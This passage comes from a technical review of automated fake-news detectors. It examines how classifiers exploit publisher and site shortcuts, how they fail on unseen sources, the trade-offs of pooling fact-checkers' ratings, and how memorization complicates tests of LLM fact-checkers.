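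The words most useful to the detector reflected editorial habits. "Said" and the names of weekdays indicated a real article, while "video", "featured" and "getty", a photo agency named in image credits, indicated a fake one. Filtering out words one by one can't remove the publisher's style because there are so many of these small cues.

Verma next trained models on some subjects and tested them on others. The training data contained Reuters' political news and fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test data contained Reuters' world news and fake articles filed under "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". The table compares the best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT.

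| Score | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, validation articles from the training subjects | 0.993 | 0.9995 |
| F1, new subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1, new subjects, best possible threshold | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| F1, new subjects, original base rate | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| Average precision, new subjects | 0.948 | 0.871 |

Most strikingly, DistilBERT fell to 0.259, catching almost every fake article but also flagging roughly 77 percent of the real ones. The problem did not show up on the validation articles, a held-out part of the training pool that developers normally use to choose between versions of a model. These articles came from the same subjects as the training articles, so the cues DistilBERT had learned still worked on them.

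Verma repeated the experiment with five random starting points. DistilBERT's F1 on the new subjects averaged 0.258, while its validation score stayed close to 1, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the failure.

### Bad ranking or a bad threshold?

The low F1 in Verma's test may have more than one cause. When the subjects changed, the share of fake articles also fell from 46.1 percent to 11.9 percent, and that drop alone would lower precision.

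The lower share of fake articles accounts for most of the linear classifier's drop in F1. The classifier caught 95 percent of the fake articles in the new subjects and wrongly flagged about 5.5 percent of the real ones, up from 0.6 percent in the random split. Because the test included almost 10,000 real articles, this meant around 530 false alarms alongside about 1,250 correct flags. Verma then discarded real articles at random until fake articles again made up 46.1 percent of the test set, which raised F1 to 0.943. This recovered about 13.6 of the 18.4 points lost, leaving a drop of 4.8 points.

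The choice of threshold also affects the results. If a detector still ranks most fake articles above most real ones, but too many real ones score above the threshold, the developer can raise the threshold. The best threshold would have lifted DistilBERT from 0.259 to 0.802. However, Verma chose this threshold using the correct labels of the test articles, and a developer moving to a new source usually doesn't have such labels.

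Verma uses average precision to estimate how much ranking ability the detectors lost. The linear classifier's score fell from 0.9995 to 0.948 and DistilBERT's from 1.000 to 0.871. Guessing would score about 0.12 on the new subjects, so both still ranked articles well. Average precision depends somewhat on the base rate, so part of the fall probably comes from a change in the base rate.

AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, was still 0.987 for the linear classifier and 0.965 for DistilBERT. But these figures are a very poor guide to what users would experience, since 30 percent of the linear classifier's flags and 85 percent of DistilBERT's were wrong.

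The failure to transfer from PolitiFact to GossipCop is harder to repair. With an AUC of about 0.6, the detectors' rankings mix real and fake stories so much that no threshold can separate them well. A little recalibration at the new site would be a reasonable remedy in Verma's subject test, but the PolitiFact-trained detectors would need to learn new cues.

### From ISOT to LIAR

In Verma's last and harshest test, the detectors were trained on all 38,826 ISOT articles that remained after cleaning, then tested on the 1,267 statements in LIAR's test set. AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the best linear classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than a program that always answered "real".

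The terms that the linear classifiers learned from ISOT don't have the same connection with the label in LIAR. Missing vocabulary is at most a partial explanation for the lost accuracy, because every LIAR statement contains at least one of these terms.

Verma's test trains a detector on articles from a single newswire, Reuters, and from flagged outlets, then tests it on PolitiFact claims from LIAR. The result therefore shows how poorly a detector of Reuters' style performs on those claims, and isn't evidence about detectors trained on PolitiFact. A detector trained on LIAR has different weaknesses, since no publisher's style determines its labels.

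The length of the items also changes, from articles averaging 415 words to claims averaging 18. Verma acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of changing the source. A detector might do better on articles from an unfamiliar collection than on single sentences.

The fall from 0.99 to near chance reflects both the change of dataset and the difference in difficulty between ISOT, which is very easy, and LIAR, which is very hard. Even Hasan and colleagues' linear model, which was trained on LIAR, was only about 62 percent accurate, so a transferred detector couldn't have been expected to come close to 99 percent.

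### What happens with unseen publishers

In Verma's subject test, all the real articles still came from Reuters. Zhou and colleagues changed the publishers too. They used the 2018 edition of NELA, which labels every article by its publisher's grade, and put different publishers in the training and test data. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

RoBERTa, given titles and articles, was 96.9 percent accurate on a random split and averaged 80.4 percent on unseen publishers. With titles alone, its accuracy fell from 85.2 to 70.4 percent, and that of a logistic regression fell from 77.5 to 67.2 percent.

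The full RoBERTa model's scores varied widely around their average. Zhou and colleagues divided the publishers in five different ways, and the scores had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, with the best above 90 percent and the worst below 60. A developer who tried only one division could easily conclude that the detector was nearly ready for use or nearly useless.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether RoBERTa could do well without learning anything about reliability. They shuffled the labels among publishers, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" became arbitrary marks, and then used a random split. RoBERTa still scored 95.0 percent, which it could only have done by learning to recognise individual publishers.

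This means that a score of 97 percent on a random split is very weak evidence that RoBERTa has learned anything more than publishers' identities. But it doesn't prove that RoBERTa learns only those identities when the labels are genuine. If RoBERTa learned nothing else, its accuracy on unseen publishers should be close to 50 percent, unless the new publishers happened to resemble old ones with the same label.

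Detectors seem to be more accurate on publishers that resemble training publishers with the same label. Zhou and colleagues divided each test publisher's distance from the nearest training publisher with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. By one common measure of distance, this ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten publishers that RoBERTa classified best and 5.8 for the ten it classified worst. The comparison is partly circular because the distances come from RoBERTa's own representation of the articles, which would tend to place a correctly classified publisher near others with the same label.

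Classifying new outlets is an obvious use for such a detector, since a list can cover publishers that someone has already graded, but it is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues classified each publisher by a majority vote over its articles, their results were worse for publishers with fewer than 100 articles.

Even the 80.4 percent figure only measures how well RoBERTa predicts a publisher's grade, which can be wrong for individual articles.

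### Changes of topic and dataset

A detector can lose very little accuracy on a new topic if real and fake items still differ in the same way. *SGG* (2020) includes a test on FakeNewsAMT, a collection of real articles and fake ones written by crowdworkers, covering six topics. Each detector was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. An earlier linear classifier was right 91 percent of the time on politics but only 51 percent on sports. The system in *SGG*, which uses the grammar checker Grammarly and the rewriting tool Spinbot alongside word vectors, scored between 93.7 and 100 percent on every topic.

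The near-perfect scores don't necessarily mean that the system could recognise falsehood in any field. Crowdworkers wrote the fake articles on all six topics, so a cue in their grammar or phrasing could work on every topic but might be useless on fake articles by professional writers.

*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a tougher test, pairing some topics with misinformation and others with real news in the training data, then reversing the pairing in the test data. On one dataset, DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, scored 80.7 percent when trained on a random sample of the same size, but 35.1 percent when trained on the skewed data. On Twitter15, the same change lowered its score from 73.9 to 47.8 percent.

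Reversing the topics lowered DeBERTa's accuracy only slightly on the two halves of FakeNewsNet, from 100 to 94.3 percent on PolitiFact and from 88.2 to 85.3 percent on GossipCop. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only a few dozen articles, so the GossipCop difference may reflect just one or two stories. Topic is only one possible shortcut, and when Wan and colleagues instead reversed the link between the label and how predictable the wording was, accuracy on GossipCop fell from 79.1 to 25.6 percent.

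These tests are deliberately harsher than a real change of source, which would rarely reverse a pattern completely, so they are better for identifying which cues a detector uses than for predicting its accuracy elsewhere. In a more ordinary cross-dataset test, Wan and colleagues trained DeBERTa on one dataset at a time and tested it on others. They again found a significant drop in performance, which they attribute to associations between the label and irrelevant features that differ from dataset to dataset.

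Wan and colleagues also built two datasets with as few stylistic cues as possible. They took questions with known answers, had a language model supply a plausible wrong answer to each, and used the same rules to turn the right and wrong answers into statements. For example, one true statement says the last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972, and its false counterpart would give another date. With style largely removed, the detectors would have needed factual knowledge to tell the statements apart, and they did only slightly better than guessing, even though they had trained on statements of the same kind.

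In *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, Suprem and Pu (2022) kept the subject roughly constant by using nine datasets about COVID-19, which included tweets, headlines and full articles. They trained on each dataset separately and tested on all nine. Their main model was a version of BERT pretrained on many tweets about the pandemic.

Across the 81 scores in the paper, F1 averaged 0.86 when training and test data came from the same dataset and 0.55 when they came from different ones, so a shared subject did not guarantee that a detector would transfer. Some detectors did transfer well. One trained on a collection of headlines and summaries scored 0.79 on a collection of articles, while others scored as low as 0.20.

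Much of this variation corresponded to the overlap between datasets, with accuracy generally higher where the overlap was greater. Suprem and Pu measured overlap by how often an item in the training data was closer to something in the new dataset than to anything else in its own.

They used this finding to let a detector abstain. During training, their method groups similar items into clusters and records each cluster's centre and label. It then finds the centre nearest to each new item, and rejects the item if the centre's label differs from the detector's answer or the item is too far away. The aim is to keep only the detector's answers on items similar to its training data.

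Abstaining on some items raised F1 to 0.94 for the detector that had scored 0.79 on articles. Another detector's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.76 on an unfamiliar dataset. The gains were often much smaller, and in one transfer F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.76. These scores cover only the items that the detector classified, so if it abstained on most of a new site's claims, a high F1 would be little help to anyone who needed the rest checked.

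### Do larger models transfer worse?

Verma's subject test and Iceland's comparison both seem to favour simpler models, but more complex models did better in other tests. RoBERTa beat logistic regression on Zhou and colleagues' unseen publishers, by 70.4 to 67.2 percent when both used only titles. When REAL-FND was moved from PolitiFact to GossipCop, it had an AUC of 0.612, compared with 0.521 for a version with a smaller network in place of BERT.

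The disagreement is partly about whether "worse" means a lower final score or a bigger drop. When the publishers changed, RoBERTa lost 14.8 points and logistic regression lost only 10.3, but RoBERTa, the larger model, still scored higher. The final score matters for choosing a detector for a new source, while the size of the drop is more useful for judging how much a random split exaggerates performance.

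A model scores higher on Iceland's F1 when its default answer matches the majority class, so that score is a poor basis for comparing old and new methods. Verma's result is stronger because DistilBERT also did worse on average precision and at the original base rate, but it covers only one model and one corpus. Verma also kept punctuation and capital letters in the text given to DistilBERT but removed them for the linear classifiers, so DistilBERT had more stylistic cues.

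A larger model can learn more of the patterns that predict the label in its training data. This helps if those patterns continue in the new data, but it can make the detector confidently wrong if they disappear or reverse. Suprem and Pu's results fit this explanation. Adjusting their whole model to each dataset, rather than only its final layer, cut F1 from 0.72 to 0.57 in one transfer but raised it from 0.43 to 0.79 in another. Across all 72 transfers, it raised average F1 slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55.

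### Does time matter?

Two of the studies found that detectors performed almost as well on articles published later than their training data. Verma trained on earlier ISOT articles and tested on later ones, and the linear classifier's average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.996. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors trained on the 2018 NELA data on each month of 2019 and found no clear decline.

Both tests cover short periods in which publishers' habits probably changed little. For instance, all of ISOT's real articles came from Reuters, so Reuters' style was as useful a cue at the end of the period as at the start. Zhou and colleagues warn that a longer gap, or a major event such as COVID-19, might have a different effect.

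A detector trained on PolitiFact claims is likely to have more trouble. AdaBoost's word list from LIAR includes "romney", "mccain", "walker" and "obamacare", which were prominent in American politics when PolitiFact checked those statements. Names like these appear less often as politicians leave office and new names replace them. The detector could lose many of its cues even if PolitiFact's rating standards stayed the same.

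## Does training on several fact-checking sites and platforms solve the problem?

Training a detector on several fact-checking sites at once helps in some tests. A detector trained on one site can fail on new material because it learned that site's usual names and phrasing. A name that mostly comes with false verdicts at PolitiFact may come with mixed verdicts at Snopes, so a detector trained on both would gain less by relying on it. But the developer first has to make the sites' ratings comparable, and the detector can learn to recognise which site a claim came from instead of whether it is true.

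### The case for pooling

More sites bring more topics, publishers and writers. Suprem and Pu found that detectors generally transferred better between datasets that overlapped, and a large, varied collection is more likely to overlap with new data.

There is also some evidence that outlets share habits a program can learn. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to rank sentences from four 2016 debates by how likely a given outlet was to check them. Nine outlets had checked 880 of the 5,415 sentences. For each outlet, the researchers compared a network trained on that outlet's choices with one trained on the choices of all nine.

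Training on all nine outlets usually gave better rankings than training on one. Average precision, averaged over the four debates, rose from 0.081 to 0.115 for FactCheck.org and from 0.079 to 0.095 for CNN. It hardly changed for PolitiFact (0.218 alone, 0.213 pooled) and fell from 0.102 to 0.076 for The Washington Post. *It Takes Nine to Smell a Rat* (2019) reports an average across the nine outlets of 0.120 for separate training and 0.128 for pooled training. The paper's own network, which learns to predict every outlet's choices at once, raised the average from 0.127 to 0.136.

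These gains are small, and predicting which claims journalists will check is a different task from judging whether those claims are true. Much of what attracts a journalist's attention is in the transcript. Gencheva and colleagues' network used cues such as whether the speaker named the opponent and whether the audience applauded, which can help predict an outlet's interest in a sentence but don't determine whether it is true.

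Pooling training data from several sources can worsen verdict prediction. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection*, combined articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop with a COVID-19 collection and split the data randomly. RoBERTa's macro-F1 on PolitiFact fell from 0.858 when trained on PolitiFact alone to 0.797 when trained on all three collections. It also fell on COVID-19, from 0.929 to 0.901, and barely changed on GossipCop. PolitiFact supplied only 826 of the 28,764 items, so patterns from the other two collections probably outweighed its own.

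Pooling worked much better on Zhu and colleagues' Chinese data, which covers nine subjects. RoBERTa's overall macro-F1 rose from 0.848 to 0.880, and on military news, which had only 343 items, it rose from 0.737 to 0.907. All of these posts came from one platform, Weibo, so pooling gave the detector more examples without adding a new source, which may be why it worked better.

Researchers call each such subject or collection a *domain*. *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks Using Domain-Gated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a "seesaw phenomenon", in which improving results in one domain worsens them in another. An average over all domains can hide this, especially if most of the test items come from one domain.

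### Making the ratings comparable

Any pooled dataset needs a label mapping. To see what such a mapping must handle, Lee and colleagues compared the two sites' ratings for the 749 Snopes claims that matched a PolitiFact claim. The ratings differed in 228 cases, which they sorted by cause.

| Cause | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes has ratings such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, which PolitiFact lacks |
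| Different focus | 59 | Both sites found that members of Congress had not received a 21 percent pay rise. Snopes chose False, PolitiFact Mostly False because office budgets had grown |
| Slightly different claims | 57 | Snopes rated True that five people died during the January 6 Capitol riot. PolitiFact rated False that only one person died that day |
| Different timing | 13 | Snopes rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine Unproven. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False |
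| Real contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose his citizenship. The sites disagreed on whether he meant only immigrants |

As Lee, Xiong and colleagues explain in *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* (2023), a student and the lead researcher independently checked whether each of the 228 pairs with different ratings really matched, and the whole team reviewed the causes. They did not check the 521 pairs whose ratings agreed, so some of those may also involve slightly different claims.

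Merging the ratings into two classes resolves few of the differences. When Lee and colleagues grouped False with Mostly False, and True with Mostly True, 193 of the 228 pairs still differed. This is probably because ratings such as Mixture, Miscaptioned and Unproven belong to neither group, so a developer has to decide what to do with each.

The 57 pairs of slightly different claims need no mapping, since both verdicts in each pair are correct, but they are difficult training examples. "Five people died" and "only one person died" share most of their words but have opposite labels, so a detector that only weighs words would learn little from the pair.

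Researchers convert fact-checkers' ratings into true and false labels in very different ways. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) collected claims from 26 English-language fact-checking sites, which used 179 labels between them. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024) reduces these to two by treating "True" as supported and everything else as refuted, which puts a Mostly True claim in the same class as a complete fabrication. *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counts only Mostly False and lower ratings as false. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023) converts every rating to a scale from 1 to 5 and leaves out the 3s. A Half True claim could therefore be labelled false, labelled true or left out, depending on the mapping.

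*FACTors* (2025) describes a dataset of 118,112 English fact-checks from 39 organisations. Each row contains the original verdict and one of six standardised ratings, so anyone who disagrees with the standardised rating can use the original verdict instead.

### How the site becomes a shortcut

Even with a good label mapping, the site an item comes from can predict its label, because sites differ in how often they rate claims true. Lee and colleagues found that True and Mostly True verdicts made up 28.65 percent of the total at Snopes but 10.95 percent at PolitiFact. If a developer pooled 10,000 items from each site with these shares and counted every other rating as "not true", the pool would contain 2,865 true items from Snopes and 1,095 from PolitiFact.

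| Site | True | Not true |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes | 2,865 | 7,135 |
| PolitiFact | 1,095 | 8,905 |

A rule could ignore the claim and rate every PolitiFact item as more suspect than every Snopes item. Because it gives only two scores, one for each site, its AUC (with ties counted as half) is the average of the share of not-true items that come from PolitiFact and the share of true items that come from Snopes.

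$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8{,}905}{16{,}040} + \frac{2{,}865}{3{,}960}\right) \approx \frac{0.555 + 0.723}{2} \approx 0.64$$

This is higher than the AUC of any PolitiFact-trained detector that Mosallanezhad and colleagues tested on GossipCop, although the rule uses no information about the claim.

Accuracy would not reveal the problem. Most items from both sites are not true, so the best rule based only on the site labels everything "not true" and is right 80.2 percent of the time. The site would still affect the scores. A logistic regression trained only on the site would give PolitiFact a weight about 1.2 higher than Snopes. With that difference, a claim whose other wording gave it a score of 0.5 as a Snopes item would score about 0.77 as a PolitiFact item.

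Removing the column that names the site doesn't solve this, because the wording often reveals the site. Lee and colleagues quote both sites' summaries of a claim about the commentator Ben Shapiro. Snopes wrote that he "received $20,832 in PPP loan forgiveness". PolitiFact began its summary with "Screenshots show that", rounded the sum and spelled out the name of the loan programme. This is only one example, but a large network trained on thousands of summaries could learn many such differences.

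A developer can remove the site cue by giving both sites the same share of true items. Discarding 1,988 of the true Snopes items would lower Snopes's share to PolitiFact's, but it would remove half of all the true items in the pool. Keeping every true item and discarding not-true ones until each site is evenly split would remove 12,080 items. Either way, a rule that uses only the site would have an AUC of exactly 0.5. Giving some items more weight in training has a similar effect without discarding anything.

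Balancing the labels does not remove the shortcuts within each site. Suppose the balanced Snopes items include 100 claims about photographs, of which 80 are not true, and 100 about history, of which 20 are not true. Half of these 200 claims are not true, but the word "photo" still predicts the label. The developer could balance each topic too, but there are far more names, topics and phrases than anyone could balance. Balancing also changes the proportion of untrue claims in the training data, so the developer would have to reset the detector's threshold before using it on ordinary material.

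### Hiding the source from the model

Another approach is to train the detector in a way that discourages it from using the source at all. Choudhry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion-guided Cross-domain Fake News Detection using Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, did this with three connected networks:

1. An extractor turns each article into a list of numbers.
2. A classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the article is real or fake.
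3. A discriminator uses the same numbers to predict which collection the article came from.

Training improves the discriminator as far as possible, while adjusting the extractor to make the discriminator fail and the classifier succeed. In simplified form, with *L* for each network's error and λ for the importance of hiding the source, the aim is:

$$\min_{\text{extractor, classifier}} \; \max_{\text{discriminator}} \; \big( L_{\text{label}} - \lambda L_{\text{source}} \big)$$

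If the method works, the numbers keep cues that predict the label in both collections and lose cues that only identify which collection an article came from. Training the discriminator doesn't require verdicts, so the developer can include unlabelled articles from the new site.

Adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 52.7 to 58.5 percent in the transfer from PolitiFact to GossipCop. Accuracy reached 69.8 percent when the extractor was also trained to help predict each article's emotion, such as anger or joy, using labels assigned by another program. But about 76 percent of FakeNewsNet's GossipCop articles are real, so if Choudhry and colleagues' sample had the same mix, always answering "real" would have been more accurate than all three versions. The networks were also trained on unlabelled GossipCop articles, so the site was not completely new to them. In the transfer from celebrity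 stories to FakeNewsAMT, the discriminator lowered accuracy from 43.2 to 39.5 percent.

Hiding the source can also conflict with predicting the label correctly. In the pooled example above, the correct labels alone help to identify the site, because guessing PolitiFact for every not-true item and Snopes for every true one would be right 59 percent of the time. The training would therefore penalise the extractor for keeping information that helps the detector label items correctly. Balancing the labels within each site before training would remove this conflict.

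Liu and colleagues tested how well four detectors that compare a claim with retrieved evidence transfer between Snopes and PolitiFact. Macro-F1 was 0.65 to 0.67 when the test claims came from the training site, and 0.49 to 0.56 when they came from the other one. Adding EANN, an earlier method whose discriminator predicts the news event, changed the cross-site scores by −0.3 to +2.4 points.

Liu and colleagues' own method instead penalises a detector if a small network can predict the verdict from the claim alone or from the evidence alone. The penalty is meant to make the detector compare the two. It raised the cross-site scores to between 0.53 and 0.58. The gain was fairly consistent, but for most detectors it recovered less than half of what they had lost.

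### Modelling each domain separately

Some developers instead give the model information about the domain, so that the same cue can count differently in politics and entertainment. A relatively simple version is *MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2022), which has several expert networks and a gate that sets how much weight each expert gets in each domain.

Zhu and colleagues developed a more elaborate system, M3FEND. It first describes an item's meaning, emotion and writing style, and combines these descriptions in several ways. It then compares the item with clusters of similar training articles stored for each domain. An article about a politician's statement on vaccines might resemble clusters from both politics and COVID-19. Finally, the system uses these similarities and the item's official domain to weight each combination, and calculates the probability that the item is fake.

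On the random split of the three English collections, M3FEND scored 0.824 on GossipCop, compared with 0.781 for RoBERTa trained on GossipCop alone. On PolitiFact, M3FEND scored 0.848, which recovered most of the drop caused by pooling the collections but was still slightly below the 0.858 for RoBERTa trained on PolitiFact alone. A version of EANN that Zhu and colleagues adapted to hide the domain scored 0.756 on PolitiFact.

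These scores cover domains the system had already seen. M3FEND has no stored memory for a new site, so it can only use what it has stored for other domains. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, measured the effect of leaving the test domain out of training. They used political articles from PolitiFact, entertainment articles from GossipCop, and COVID-19 articles from a separate collection. They trained each system either on all three domains or only on the two that were not in the test. The table shows AUC.

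| System and training data | Politics | Entertainment | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EANN, all three domains | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.682 |
| EANN, test domain unseen | 0.537 | 0.609 | 0.568 |
| M3FEND, all three domains | 0.937 | 0.905 | 0.919 |
| M3FEND, test domain unseen | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| DAUD, all three domains | 0.982 | 0.952 | 0.962 |
| DAUD, test domain unseen | 0.792 | 0.754 | 0.741 |

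M3FEND lost 60 to 65 percent of its advantage over guessing when the test domain was missing from its training data. It still did better than EANN in every unseen domain, which is surprising because EANN's approach of hiding the domain should help most when the domain is new. But EANN was weak even when trained on all three domains, so the gap may be due more to the overall strength of the two systems than to hiding the domain.

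DAUD, Yang and colleagues' own system, held up best. It uses a language model to summarise articles and to profile the people who shared or commented on them, and it relies partly on people who were active in more than one domain. A platform with entirely different users would have no such overlap, and Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work. The domains differ in subject as well as source, so these results can't show how much of the loss comes from each.

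The best method may depend on which collection is left out of training. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) reports a similar test on PolitiFact, GossipCop and a collection called ChronoFake. Its system, DelSA, selects evidence to fit a story's date. DelSA scored highest on GossipCop and ChronoFake but slightly below another system on PolitiFact.

### From checked claims to raw posts

A detector trained on several fact-checking sites is still trained on claims that journalists have tidied up. To train it on social media posts instead, a developer has to attach verdicts to them. Pilarski and colleagues did this by finding replies on Twitter, now X, that linked to articles by Snopes, PolitiFact or TruthOrFiction. They assumed that each reply was checking the post above it.

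A link alone doesn't show that the post and the article are about the same claim. Pilarski and colleagues therefore used a language model to compare each post, including any text extracted from the images attached to 18 percent of the posts, with the claim in the article. They discarded pairs below a similarity threshold, which left 45,368 posts. Two research assistants then rated a sample, and judged 81.4 percent of the pairs that the model had accepted to be at least "somewhat related". Nearly a fifth were not, so a detector trained on these posts would learn some verdicts that belong to other claims. A post that mocks a false rumour could also get the rumour's label, because it may repeat most of the rumour's words.

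Pilarski and colleagues compared these posts with 18,805 posts that had received Community Notes, which are corrections or comments written by the platform's users. Both sets of checks date from January 2021 to October 2022. Only 581 posts, or 0.9 percent of all the posts checked, appeared in both sets. On those 581, the two groups' majority verdicts agreed 80.2 percent of the time, with much higher agreement on misleading posts than on accurate ones.

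The two groups checked different kinds of posts. Accounts whose posts received notes had, on average, almost five times as many followers as accounts whose posts received replies with links. Of the notes, 86 percent were on posts that started a conversation, compared with 44 percent of the replies with links. The note writers judged 86.8 percent of their targets misleading, compared with 76.2 percent in the linked articles. Pooling equal numbers of verdicts from both groups would therefore create another shortcut. By the same calculation as for Snopes and PolitiFact, predicting the verdict only from which group had checked a post would give an AUC of about 0.59.

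Notes are also less consistent as labels. On posts with several notes, an average of 83.1 percent of the notes agreed with the majority, compared with 97.9 percent for replies linking to professional fact-checks. However, Pilarski and colleagues included every note, whether or not other users had rated it helpful. A dataset limited to notes the platform displayed might be more reliable, but it would be smaller and would add another layer of selection.

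### Where new labels will come from

A detector needs recent verdicts as well as varied ones, because names and topics go out of date. The supply from professional fact-checkers became less secure in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. The programme had paid organisations including PolitiFact to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. Their existing archives are still usable, but losing this income could lead them to publish fewer new fact-checks, particularly of the viral posts that Meta was paying them to check.

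The other decision was Google's, announced in June 2025, to stop using ClaimReview to display fact-checks in its search results. ClaimReview is a standard markup that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that software can read the claim, the verdict and the checker's name, which makes it much easier to collect verdicts from many sites. Fact-checkers can still add the markup, but they have less reason to, so datasets that depend on it could begin to miss articles or whole sites. A developer could collect those articles directly, but would have to write and maintain a separate program for each site.

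User-written notes could fill some of the gap on social platforms. But if a developer switched from professional verdicts to notes at some date in the dataset, the kinds of posts, the share labelled misleading and the consistency of the labels would all change at that date. A detector could then use signs of a post's age as a shortcut for predicting its label.

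## Do large language models and web search remove the dependence on one source?

Pooling gives a detector more verdicts to learn from, but a prompted language model can work without any. Its developers did not fit it to PolitiFact's ratings, so it is less likely to treat a politician's name or a turn of phrase as a sign of falsehood. It has also learned from a vast amount of text about the world. A model trained on decades of economic news, for example, may well identify correctly whether the American economy has ever shrunk, which a logistic regression has no way to determine.

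It is hard to test whether large language models and web search remove the dependence on one source, because most test claims come from the same few websites. The model's training text may include the claim and its verdict, or a web search may return the fact-check itself. Either way, the model can score well without working out whether the claim is true.

### Early scores

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, on LIAR. The model labelled 70.9 percent of the statements correctly without search and 75.6 percent with Google results. Detectors trained on LIAR had reached about 62 percent.

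Thibault and colleagues ran an early 2024 version of GPT-4 on two dozen datasets. Web search raised its F1 from 81.4 to 90.6 percent on a set of Snopes claims and from 63.6 to 69.7 percent on LIAR-New, but lowered it from 50.7 to 44.8 percent on LIAR. LIAR's statements have no dates, which may have made it harder to find the right evidence. Newer models score higher, but the effect of search is still uneven.

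Some of GPT-4's apparent errors on LIAR-New were reasonable answers. Two experts read its explanations for 100 answers that disagreed with PolitiFact's label and eventually judged 55 valid and 30 invalid. The count of 55 is rough, because the experts initially agreed on only 60 percent of the explanations. Scoring a model against one site's verdicts can therefore count valid answers as errors, even if the model learned nothing from that site.

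### Claims the model may remember

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training text ends. A test on a claim is *contaminated* if that text included the claim along with its verdict or later news about it, because the model may be reproducing a memorized answer.

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,212 Snopes items from January 2016 to October 2024 by asking several models to rate each item's plausibility from 1 to 10, without search. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on the older items but clearly worse on those from around and after its cutoff in October 2023. Adding Google results largely restored its performance.

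One of the later items said that the comedian Steve Harvey had died in an accident in early 2024. A model might guess from general knowledge that this was a celebrity death hoax, but it would need recent news to be sure. A search could also find the Snopes article debunking the claim, so the recovery doesn't prove that GPT-4o used independent evidence.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure memory more directly. They took claims from AVeriTeC, a collection drawn from about 50 fact-checking organisations, and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders. Without any evidence, Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, recognised 42 percent of the true claims as true when the names were visible, but only 13 percent when they were hidden. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 percent because it correctly labelled more of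 the false claims, which were the majority.

Hiding names also removes information that anyone would need to judge a claim. For example, "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine against an unnamed person. To allow for this, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims. GPT-2-XL labelled more of the true claims as true after masking, so they attribute most of Qwen's drop to memory. But GPT-2-XL was less accurate than always answering "false", so it is a weak control.

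A fact-checking model can reasonably use what it remembers about how events turned out, but this is a problem for the test because the model won't have that advantage on new claims.

### Why recent PolitiFact claims became easier

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on 9,244 PolitiFact claims from June 2015 to August 2024 and found the opposite trend. Without search, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.753 on claims from 2015 to 2018 and 0.822 on claims from 2021 to 2024. The models' performance kept rising on claims from 2024, even though memory should have helped less with claims made after their training cutoffs.

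The improvement came mainly from the false claims. GPT-4o's plausibility ratings for true claims stayed roughly stable over the years, while its ratings for false ones fell. Chen and colleagues read examples and found that older false claims, though often exaggerated, tended to require research in public records or legislative history. Newer ones were more sensational and easier to reject on common sense. A growing share of claims was also rated False instead of Mostly False.

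RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, was used to check whether world knowledge explained the trend. Trained on PolitiFact claims from 2015 and tested on those from 2016, it had an AUC of 0.680. Trained on claims from 2022 and tested on those from 2023 and 2024, it reached 0.765, about as good as prompted GPT-3.5. Its training data could not have covered events from 2023, and it had only 638 claims from 2022 to train on, compared with 1,230 from 2015. The wording or subject matter of the claims must therefore have become more predictive.

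Chen and colleagues also tried removing the speaker's name, removing the date and paraphrasing the claims. The upward trend remained after each change, so it does not depend on one obvious cue.

A rising score on new PolitiFact claims is poor evidence that a model will work on other sources. A prompted model can detect sensational content without being trained on any verdicts, but that cue would be less useful for a strange but true story on Snopes. Models without search did little better than guessing on a harder set of recent news stories that Chen and colleagues had rewritten to contain errors.

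### A direction for falsehood

Looking inside the models gives a more hopeful result. In *Latent Fact-Checking*, Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested whether the internal activity of eleven fairly small models separates true claims from false ones, even when the models' written answers do not. They did not retrain any of the models.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Barcelos and colleagues added a true-or-false question to each training claim and recorded the activations twice, once with the answer "true" filled in and once with "false". Averaging each set over all the claims and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, *v*. A new claim, with no question attached, has activations *h*, and its position along the direction is

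$$z = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

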